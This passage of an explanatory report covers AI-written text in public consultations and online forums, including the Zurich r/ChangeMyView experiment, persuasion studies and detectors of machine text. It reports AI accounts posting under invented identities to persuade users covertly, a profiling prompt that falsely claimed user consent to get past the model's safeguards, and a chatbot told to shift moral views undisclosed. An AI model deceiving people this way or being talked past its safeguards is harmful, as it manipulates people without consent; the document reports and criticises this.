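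The three denials matter as individual cases. Unless all three people had forgotten, somebody filed at least one comment under the name of a person who had not agreed. That is a more serious accusation than using AI to draft a letter, and it does not depend on who or what wrote the emails. CiviClick's records of who clicked, when, and from what address would be far better evidence than a survey, but an investigator would probably have to compel the company to produce them.

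There were similar complaints elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written to them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air quality rules in a campaign run through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company paid by a business group, the Bay Area Council, sent at least 85 letters against the Bay Area's gas water heater rule. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but neither has explained what the money was for.

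### Why the board voted no

The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, so they would have passed if two members had changed sides. The emails could have changed the outcome, and agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. But several other pressures on the board could have done so too.

Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor for the region, warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes. Southern California Gas and its allies had spent months lobbying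 mayors and other local officials, partly with misleading information, according to Takemura.

Many of the people who credit the emails with the defeat of the rules have a reason to do so. Klink said in the sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but later told a reporter that the campaign was one part of a larger effort. Supporters of the rules want the board to vote again, and their case is stronger if fake comments caused the defeat. The district's spokeswoman could not say whether the emails had influenced the board. Testimony from the seven members who voted no would help settle the question, although they may not want to admit to having been fooled, and may not know which of many pressures mattered most.

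After the vote, the board sent the rules back to a committee without a timetable. In March 2026 the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) announced that 22 state and local elected officials had asked the state's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate the southern and Bay Area campaigns. It described the 20,000 emails as AI-generated, though nobody had established that they were. When Takemura reported on the case that month, no prosecutor had opened a formal investigation.

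### A total without the comments

The British bots added 90,835 responses to the total by sending each one separately. Until September 2026, one person could add up to 999,999 to the total on the US government's main comment site by typing a number into a form.

Marcum and Haddad, who had exposed the loophole, later looked for signs that others had used it. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025, they compared the number of comments received with the number posted. The two numbers were close for most rules. But a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus Canada aircraft, a type of document that usually attracts a handful of comments, had 656,575 received and 4 posted. A Copyright Office rule on paying royalties had 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that somebody had inflated these totals, but they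 could not think of another explanation.

A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted is not enough by itself. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains much of the gap for its recent water rule, on which it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095.

Six days after closing the loophole, the agency that runs the site relabeled the count to show that it includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals. The public count for Marcum and Haddad's test docket is still 1,037,743 submissions, of which 4,477 are posted.

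### Real people with machine help

Some bulk commenting is sincere. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that uses AI to help people object to housing projects and can send a person's objection to every project under review. A program writes at least some of the text and submits it, but the named person is real and wants the projects stopped.

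Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in the same article, points out that online commenting lets people take part in consultations when caring duties, shift work or disabilities keep them from attending meetings. A project that people care about can easily draw thousands of genuine comments this way, so volume alone is a poor reason for suspicion.

Christopher Cabaldon, a Californian state senator and former mayor, shares Kreps and Kriner's worry about the loss of effort, and asks how a mayor can know what matters to the public if AI removes that effort. In February 2026 he introduced a bill, SB 1159, that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and specify that a "member of the public" does not include an AI system or a robot.

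The second part is easy to accept, but it would not have resolved the South Coast case, where the emails carried real people's names and the dispute was over whether those people had agreed. The first part could hurt the people Hickler has in mind. Someone who asks a chatbot to turn a complaint into a formal letter is still a member of the public, and an agency that tried to filter out machine-written text could not tell that letter from one in a fake campaign.

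Checking identity avoids that problem but has other drawbacks. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests asking for a ZIP code or a question about the person's stake in the issue. Honest respondents could answer easily, but a campaign with a list of real names often has their addresses too. A stricter agency could count a comment only after the named sender had answered a confirmation email. That would stop most uses of stolen names, unless the campaign also controlled the email addresses, but it would exclude honest people who missed the message. At the response rate the South Coast district got, the agency would discard 97 of every 100 comments, though the district sent its question after the event.

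## The Reddit persuasion experiment and controlled studies of discussion

In the cases described so far, machine-written text drew replies, inflated totals and made people angry, but nobody measured whether it changed readers' minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure this on a Reddit forum without telling its users. Other researchers have studied people who agreed to take part. Together, these studies cover effects on people's opinions, on the quality of the discussion, and on participants' trust that the others are real people. These effects are easy to confuse, but a tool that improves one can damage another.

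### Bots on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a subreddit with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment makes the original poster reconsider or modify their view, the poster awards it a "delta", named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for change. Few other places keep a public record of persuasion, so the forum attracts researchers. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts.

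The Zurich researchers, whose names the university and the moderators withheld, posted their models' comments live. Their write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the process:

1. A language model discarded new posts that nobody could answer without knowledge of events after December 2023, the earliest date at which the models' own knowledge stopped.
2. A program assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability.
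3. In the "personalization" condition, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Models drafted 16 replies. In the "generic" condition they saw only the post, and in the personalization condition they also saw the guesses. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas, so that it would match the forum's style.
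5. Another language model picked the best draft in a knockout tournament.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The moderators later released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments in the archive, which came from 33 accounts and had a median length of 226 words.

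Many of the comments were written in the voice of an invented person, such as a male rape survivor, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label every comment and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person, 65% appealed to personal experience, and three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or reports. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human comments made no claim to authority.

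Some of their other figures are less informative. They found disagreement in 93% of the comments and a lower rate in human comments, but the forum's rules require direct replies to a post to disagree with it. They also report that 46% of the comments "targeted" an identity, but they counted any reference to a social group, including a comment that merely mentions teenagers. The archive does not show which condition or model produced each comment, and they did not test whether the invented identities helped to win deltas.

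### What the delta rates compare

The researchers reported these results for the 478 posts they analyzed:

| Source of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The researchers concluded that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. Random assignment supports comparisons among the three machine conditions. Personalized comments beat generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly eight points. Profiling people from their posting history, the most intrusive part of the experiment, therefore had no detectable benefit. The community-aligned comments did about half as well as the others. This may be because they imitated the forum's style, but they also came from a different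 model.

The comparison with people is much weaker because the researchers could not assign human comments at random. The human rate of 2.7% is one delta for every 37 direct replies, and a popular post can attract dozens. Some of those replies are a single hurried sentence, and others arrive after the poster has stopped reading. Each machine comment was the best of 16 drafts, was a couple of hundred words long and usually appeared early. The researchers reported that their result held when they controlled for how soon a comment arrived, but they did not control for effort.

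Munger, who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, makes this objection in *do not worry about ethical implications* and adds that the comparison ignores whether the comments are true. An honest commenter can only draw on their own life, while a model can invent any life that suits the argument. Munger argues that it is no surprise if false stories optimized to persuade do so better than true ones.

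The researchers had tried to deal with the problem of effort by comparing their conditions with individual users. The rate for personalized comments was in the 99th percentile among people who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year, and in the 98th among "experts", who also had at least 30 earlier deltas. Munger calls the 99th-percentile claim "completely meaningless", which goes too far. People with 30 deltas clearly care about persuading others, and comparing the models with them removes most of the careless commenters. But an expert's average includes quick replies as well as careful ones, and the comparison is still between invented stories and mostly true ones. The researchers' remark that their result approached thresholds associated with "existential AI risks" puts far too much weight on a score from one forum.

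Munger's other objection is that the researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on, because those posts had since been deleted. The deletions happened after the comments appeared, so the comments may have affected which posts survived. Posts that stay up also probably have more engaged authors, who may award more deltas. Munger thinks this bias could explain the whole effect.

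Dropping the posts probably exaggerated the models' advantage, but the published figures suggest that this could explain only part of the gap. If the three conditions were about the same size, the 478 comments won about 70 deltas. Even if none of the comments on the 583 dropped posts had won any, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure. The Decoder's totals give a similar rate of 7.7%.

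*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) raises the possibility that the models were persuading other models, because Reddit now carries so much machine-written text. The experimenters had no way to check who was behind the other accounts. If some of the posters were bots, their deltas don't measure human opinion. The "human" baseline would also include bot comments if some of the commenters were bots. Nobody has shown that either was common enough to matter. To produce the reported gap, bots would have to make up a large share of the accounts awarding deltas and also prefer machine-written comments.

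It is also unclear how much a delta means. In one example from the write-up, someone argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, then gave a delta to a critic for "helping me considering factors that I previously ignored". That person may still have held the original view. Nobody asked the posters a week or a month later what they believed. The posters had also asked strangers to change their minds, so the rates would probably be lower among people who had not.

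The experiment is decent evidence that long, prompt, carefully selected machine-written comments, many with false life stories, won deltas more often than the average human reply. It provides little evidence of how a model compares with an honest person who tries equally hard.

### The reaction

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. (Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract describes a backlash that halted the experiment, but their own chronology shows that it was already over.)

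The moderators objected that the accounts had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, impersonated people, and manipulated users who had not consented. They asked the university to block publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators had happily helped other researchers who asked first. One moderator objected to researchers actively manipulating members instead of observing them.

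The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but defended the study. They argued that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm.

Some of these defenses are weaker than others. The posters had asked for counterarguments, but not for a false claim to be a rape survivor, which the researchers let through when they checked the comments. The researchers' preregistered plan, which Munger quotes, allowed them to review a comment shortly after posting it, when people could already have read it. It also required them to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated and to discard the post from the data.

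The researchers were right that telling a poster "a model wrote this" would have changed what they were measuring, but they could have asked the moderators for permission without telling each user. Researchers can also study openly labeled bots. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that their bot broadened the range of arguments even when they disclosed that it was an AI.

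The instructions for the profiling model are harder to defend. They said that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model did not need to consider ethics or privacy, but none of the users had done so. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the instructions, which asked the model to look for "implicit clues" such as regional slang, references to first jobs, and gendered language. Munger thinks the false statement was meant to get around the model's ethical safeguards, which seems likely.

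The write-up stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to the university, though, the committee received a request in April 2024 covering four studies of whether AI could reduce polarization, one of which involved online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules completely, but this advice was not binding. Alpert and Adams add that the researchers had approval for arguments based on values and later switched to personalized ones without asking the committee again.

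At first the university defended the project. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the study "yields important insights", that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, argued more mildly in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even when those are low.

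Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands, and said that Reddit had banned the accounts. The researchers decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also apologized to the forum's users and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised an investigation and a stricter review process, which would include consulting online communities before experiments on them.

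The paper was withdrawn, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy of the write-up, and people still cite the rates. Without the researchers' data, nobody outside the team can check how they calculated the human baseline or whether the dropped posts differed from the rest.

The researchers reported that no user had ever raised the suspicion that AI wrote the comments. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, and according to Alpert and Adams, it had removed 21 of the 34. Reddit has login and network records that users cannot see, but it still missed 13 accounts.

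### Persuasion with a proper comparison

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison that the Zurich experiment lacked. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with either an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, which let the researchers subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

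The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
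| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved participants' views by about 13 points, and none of the 275 individual human persuaders clearly did better. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The last row of the table covers 43 of the debaters, who returned for a second study after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool showed them their old transcripts and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

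In the first study, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from how much information it could deliver in a short conversation.

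Conditions on forums are different. Nobody in a thread can see how long a comment took to write, so a person with a free evening can produce as much material as a model, although few people would do so for every post. A bot also faces a trade-off between persuading people and blending in, because writing short comments like everyone else's would give up much of its advantage. The poor result of Zurich's community-aligned condition is consistent with this trade-off, but it is only one result and has other possible explanations.

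People may change their answers on a rating scale without changing what they do. In their final study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. The studies involved private conversations between one persuader and a participant who had signed up to talk, whereas a forum has spectators, competing arguments and many readers who never reply.

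*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that such changes can last. In that experiment, a chatbot had about five minutes to discuss an immoral act that the participant had rated from 1 to 9. It was instructed to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down without telling the participant. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one when asked again, even without persuasion, so the result depends heavily on the comparison with people who did not get the persuasive chat. The experiment also tested only private chats on moral questions, so it does not show how long a change of view marked by a delta lasts.

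Machine-written text can influence the person who posts it as well as those who read it. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, as did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Most people do not feel strongly about the topic, and the survey came soon after the writing. Still, if thousands of forum members used the same slanted assistant, its slant would enter the discussion through real people who sincerely agree with what they post, and bot detection would not find it.

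### The quality of discussion

In another 2023 experiment, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired about 1,600 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to reword their messages, such as restating the other person's point or sounding more polite. The other person in these pairs rated the conversation more highly and showed more respect for the opposing side's right to its view, but opinions on guns did not change. The study is useful for separating improvements in conversation from persuasion, since a tool that persuaded people while making them feel heard would be much more troubling.

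In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the model a larger role. Their "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, took the opinions of a small group's members on a political question and drafted a statement that all of them might endorse. The members criticized the draft and the model revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, a real but modest preference, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Nobody in a forum has the job of summing up for everyone, so the result applies more to organized deliberation than to comment threads.

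Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, studied something closer to ordinary online discussion. They put 680 Americans into groups of five on a website resembling Reddit. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, about whether cats are smarter than dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one tool built on GPT-4o, either a chatbot beside the thread, suggested opening lines, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

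The tools increased the amount people wrote. Text in the chatbot groups averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. Members of groups with suggested opening lines took part more equally and were more likely to get a reply. But no tool improved the discussion for the people reading it. Participants gave more "dislike" reactions in all four AI conditions. They found comments less informative and lower in quality in the groups with the chatbot or opening lines, and rated replies to their own comments lower with every tool except the ready-made replies.

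The feedback tool had the most encouraging result. In the feedback groups, people felt that 42.5% of the other participants shared their values, compared with 33.9% in the groups without AI. The feedback tool was also the only one that responded to something the participant had already written.

When offered ready-made replies, people picked the agreeing one 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21%. On the political topic, they picked the agreeing one 51% of the time. If many members choose this way, a thread will look friendlier and more united than its members are, even if every account is genuine.

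Møller and colleagues also report that AI use lowered the quality of later comments in a thread, even those by people who had not used it. This is the most important claim for a forum and the hardest to establish, because participants chose whether and when to use the tools, and they may have turned to them in threads that were already going badly. The researchers also assigned groups, not individuals, to conditions, so each tool went to only about 25 groups. Because people who have just talked to one another tend to give similar ratings, the 680 participants provide less evidence than 680 independent ones would.

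Other studies have found that readers like machine-written comments. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), participants were 8.51 times more likely to choose a language model's comment as constructive than a human's. The model's comments were longer and used more features of argument, such as connecting words and verbs of reasoning. Arsenault and Kreps found that AI help raised the quality ratings of public comments.

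These results may not conflict with Møller and colleagues' findings. The earlier participants judged comments as pieces of writing, and a long, orderly paragraph does well when judged that way. In a ten-minute conversation about cats, people may want short, personal replies, and several participants complained that the AI's text was generic and impersonal. The drawbacks of machine help may also depend on the setting. An official reading a consultation response, for example, needs the argument and may not care how it sounds.

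### Suspicion and trust

After the discussions, Møller and colleagues asked participants whether they thought each of the others had used AI. In the groups without AI, people suspected 13.8% of their fellow participants, although the groups had no AI tool and the rules forbade outside ones. A few may have cheated, but most of these suspicions were probably false. In the groups with AI, people suspected between 37.7% and 43.6%.

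People in those groups may have recognized machine-written text, or they may have guessed that others had an AI tool because they had just received one themselves. The study cannot separate the two explanations. In the chatbot groups, 94% of participants used the assistant at least once, but only 13 to 16% of comments directly overlapped with its text. Participants therefore underestimated how many others had used AI at all and overestimated how many had posted its words.

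Outside the laboratory, accusations of AI use have become harsher. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, studied 25 million comments posted between 2023 and 2026 on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They used a language model to judge 7,500 sampled accusations. The share with an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" now accounts for 94% of the insults. Older terms for fake posting, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise, so people had not simply become ruder about everything they distrusted. (The tenfold rise is in the share of accusations that use an insult. It does not mean that accusations became ten times as common.)

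Their reading of 300 confirmed accusations suggests that accusers' purposes had changed as well. Early accusers tended to mock, while later ones more often policed who belonged in the discussion or protested against AI in general.

Miklian and Katsos compared comments that people had accused of being AI-written with similar comments that nobody had accused. Their most surprising finding was that the features of prose that statistically distinguish machine-written from human text did not predict which human comments drew an accusation. They conclude that the accusations enforce a group's idea of authenticity rather than screen for AI, and add that better detectors would not stop the accusations.

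The first half of that conclusion needs some caution because it depends on knowing that people wrote the accused comments, which is difficult on an open forum. Accusers may also have relied on something other than the prose, such as the posting speed that exposed the GPT-3 account on Reddit in 2020.

Still, readers' ideas of how machines write seem unreliable. People who judged discussions for *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) described the machine-written ones as too polite and formal, with too little swearing and too much agreement. Like the expectations of the tweet readers in *When Detection Fails*, these also fit many careful human writers, who can avoid being accused of using a machine only by writing worse.

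Suspicion can damage a forum that depends on good faith, as well as harming people who are falsely accused. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they did not. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if bots became common, since they changed their mind only when they believed they were talking to a person. If many people feel that way, distrust would reduce the influence of honest people as well as bots. Nobody has published a measurement of trust on the forum before and after the disclosure.

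### A forecast about coordinated accounts

The Zurich accounts worked alone. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive has 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads, so an account rarely had another in the same thread to agree with it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about accounts that work together.

According to the Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is "synthetic consensus". Many AI personas that convincingly imitate real users could make a fringe opinion look like the majority's, and people might then change their views or their idea of what is normal. This would work differently from the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, because people would be influenced by how many others seem to agree, even if the arguments were mediocre.

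*AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* is a forecast. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst "foresee" swarms that behave like a coordinated organism, unlike the simpler botnets of the past. The components of such swarms clearly exist, as the four fast-posting accounts on Moltbook showed. But Moltbook's readers were mostly other agents, and none of the experiments covered here tested whether a crowd of machine-written comments changes people's minds more than a single good one.

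The paper recommends reducing the rewards for fake engagement and looking for statistically unlikely agreement between accounts. This search would have caught the template comments of 2017, but it would also flag form letters that real people signed.

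## Detectors that work from the text alone

In most of the cases so far, people caught the programs through posting speed, network addresses or account histories. Someone who has only the text must rely on statistical differences between human and machine writing, which researchers have developed several ways to measure.

### Counting words

In the oldest method, a program counts how often each word and each n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) appears in a collection of human texts and in a collection of machine-written ones. It gives each word or n-gram a weight that reflects how much more common it is in one collection than in the other. To judge a new text, the program adds up the weights of the words and n-grams that the text contains.

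Pangram (2025), explaining why its detector needs a minimum number of words, reported that "delve" was nearly 15 times as common in its machine-written texts as in its human ones. Suppose one comment in 20 on a forum is machine-written, so the odds that a given comment is machine-written are 1 to 19. Finding "delve" multiplies those odds by about 15, to 15 to 19, so the comment is still slightly more likely to be human. If it also contains a phrase that is five times as common in machine text, the odds become 75 to 19, or about 80%. This assumes that the two signs are independent, which they seldom are, since a writer who likes one formal expression probably likes others. Most comments contain no such words.

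Simple counts can work well on longer texts. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, including a simple classifier that used 23 surface statistics, such as the spread of sentence lengths and the frequency of punctuation and digits. The classifier caught 79% of the machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the human ones. The best method that scored text with a language model caught 50% and wrongly flagged 0.8%. Part of the classifier's success was probably an artifact of the data, because the human passages were excerpts from web pages and the machine-written ones were complete compositions, so it could partly learn to recognize an excerpt.

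### Ranking each word

In 2019, Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush published GLTR, a tool that runs a text through a language model and records each word's probability and rank among the model's predictions, given the words before it. Programs that generate text mostly pick highly ranked words, while people often pick lower-ranked ones. GLTR colors a word green if it was in the model's top 10, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise.

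Take the comment "The parking charge will ruin my accordion shop." With invented probabilities, the words after "The parking charge" might look like this:

| Word | Probability | Rank | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| will | 0.30 | 1 | green |
| ruin | 0.004 | 38 | yellow |
| my | 0.06 | 4 | green |
| accordion | 0.00001 | 9,000 | purple |
| shop | 0.08 | 3 | green |

If the comment had continued "will hurt local businesses", the probabilities might have been 0.30, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.60, and every word would have been green.

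Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number that measures how unpredictable the text is to the model. It is the nth root of the reciprocal of their product, where n is the number of words. For "will hurt local businesses" the product is 0.00252 and the perplexity is about 4.5, as if the model had been choosing among four or five equally likely words each time. For "will ruin my accordion shop" the perplexity is about 112.

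The accordion is decent evidence that a person wrote the text, but the green sentence is poor evidence of a machine because thousands of people have written that parking charges hurt local businesses.

### Comparing a text with its rewordings

GLTR also has no access to the prompt. If someone tells a chatbot to complain on behalf of an accordion shop, the chatbot is very likely to use the word "accordion", but the detector's model still gives the word the same tiny probability as before.

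DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, reduces this problem by comparing a text with slight rewordings of itself. A second model makes many rewordings, replacing some of the words in each. The score is the original's log probability minus the average log probability of the rewordings. Most rewordings keep the subject, so an unusual subject affects the score less.

A sentence's score is its log probability under the model minus the average for its rewordings. A high score suggests a machine, because a generated text already consists of the model's preferred words and almost any change makes it less probable. In "will hurt local businesses", changing "hurt" to "harm", which has a probability of 0.02, halves the sentence's probability, and changing "local" to "nearby", which has a probability of 0.01, divides it by 35. In natural logarithms these are drops of 0.7 and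 3.6, so the sentence scores about 2.1. In "will ruin my accordion shop", changing "ruin" to "hurt" makes the sentence 10 times as probable, and changing "accordion" to "coffee", which has a probability of 0.005, makes it 500 times as probable, so the sentence scores about −4.3. (These figures ignore the effect of each change on the words that follow.)

Scoring all those rewordings is slow. Fast-DetectGPT (Guangsheng Bao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step by using the probabilities a language model gives to every possible word at each position. In a single pass through the text, the program can calculate from these probabilities the average score that alternative words would have received and how widely their scores would have varied.

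Binoculars, published by Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues in the same year, uses two related language models. It measures how surprising the text is to the first model, then divides that by how surprising the second model's own word choices would have been to the first. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Suppose a comment about accordions has an average surprise of 3.0, and the second model's choices would have averaged 3.6. The ratio is 0.83. A blander comment might have an average surprise of only 2.0 where the second model's choices would have averaged 1.9, giving a ratio of 1.05. Binoculars would rate the blander comment as more likely to be human, even though it is more predictable, because its words were more surprising than the second model's choices would have been.

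### Trained classifiers

Unlike DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, a trained classifier needs examples of machine-written text to learn from. Its developers show a neural network many texts labeled human or machine and adjust its parameters until its answers match the labels. In 2019, OpenAI released a classifier for detecting GPT-2's output, which it made by further training a language model called RoBERTa.

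Pangram works in the same general way. According to Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*, the detector splits a text into windows and judges each one separately, so it can report that only part of a document looks machine-written. Much of its accuracy seems to come from how the company chooses its training examples. According to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the developers run a partly trained detector over a large stock of human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training data, along with machine-written texts on the same subjects, and train it again. They repeat this cycle so that the detector gets the most practice on the human writing that looks most like a machine's.

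A classifier learns whatever differences separate its human and machine-written training examples, including accidental ones. Ozaman's machine-written training passages tended to be shorter than the human ones, and 18.5% of them had under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human passages. One of the resulting classifiers wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when Ozaman cut them to their first 50 words. It had apparently learned to treat shortness as a sign of machine writing, which would lead it to wrongly flag many people's short comments in an online discussion.

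### Published scores and later ones

Detectors usually do worse in other people's tests than in their makers'. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, note that the paper introducing Fast-DetectGPT reported an AUROC of 0.9887. (AUROC is the same measure as AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.) Three later papers reported 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46 for the same detector.

Creo and Ranganath ran their own comparison on 5,000 texts, half of them human, from 15 kinds of writing. Some of the results were:

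| Detector | Method | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | Trained classifier that quotes its evidence | 0.927 | 63.8% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 0.913 | 4.2% |
| EditLens, from Pangram | Trained classifier | 0.911 | 58.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison with alternative words | 0.861 | 59.0% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | Trained classifier | 0.777 | 33.1% |
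| LogRank | Average rank of each word, as in GLTR | 0.757 | 23.2% |
| Binoculars | Ratio of two models' surprise | 0.616 | 1.4% |

TELL is their own detector, and it had an advantage because its training data came from the same collections as the test. The MAGE row is more useful for choosing a detector. MAGE's AUROC is almost as high as TELL's, but it catches almost no machine-written text at low false-positive rates, because it gives a few human texts some of its highest scores.

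Binoculars came near the bottom here, but it was the best of the three detectors that Janga and Zhan tested. The difference may come from the pair of language models it uses, since its performance depends heavily on them. In Ozaman's results for Kazakh, Binoculars reached an AUROC of 0.931 with one pair and 0.509 with another. Performance also depends on which model wrote the text. When *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) calibrated Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on Reddit comments, Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect only those from GPT-4o, and Binoculars only those from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

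### False accusations

OpenAI said that its 2019 detector was 95% accurate on text from GPT-2, though later evaluations found much lower accuracy. It later released newer detectors, including one for the ChatGPT era that it withdrew in 2023 because it was not accurate enough. The same year, news outlets reported that detectors were flagging the US Constitution as AI-generated. This is probably because some detectors look for text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. The Constitution appears so often in training data that models can reproduce it almost word for word.

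The best-known failure of these detectors is flagging essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. According to Schnell, the average false-positive rate was 61.3%. The detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89. Those 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, probably because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%.

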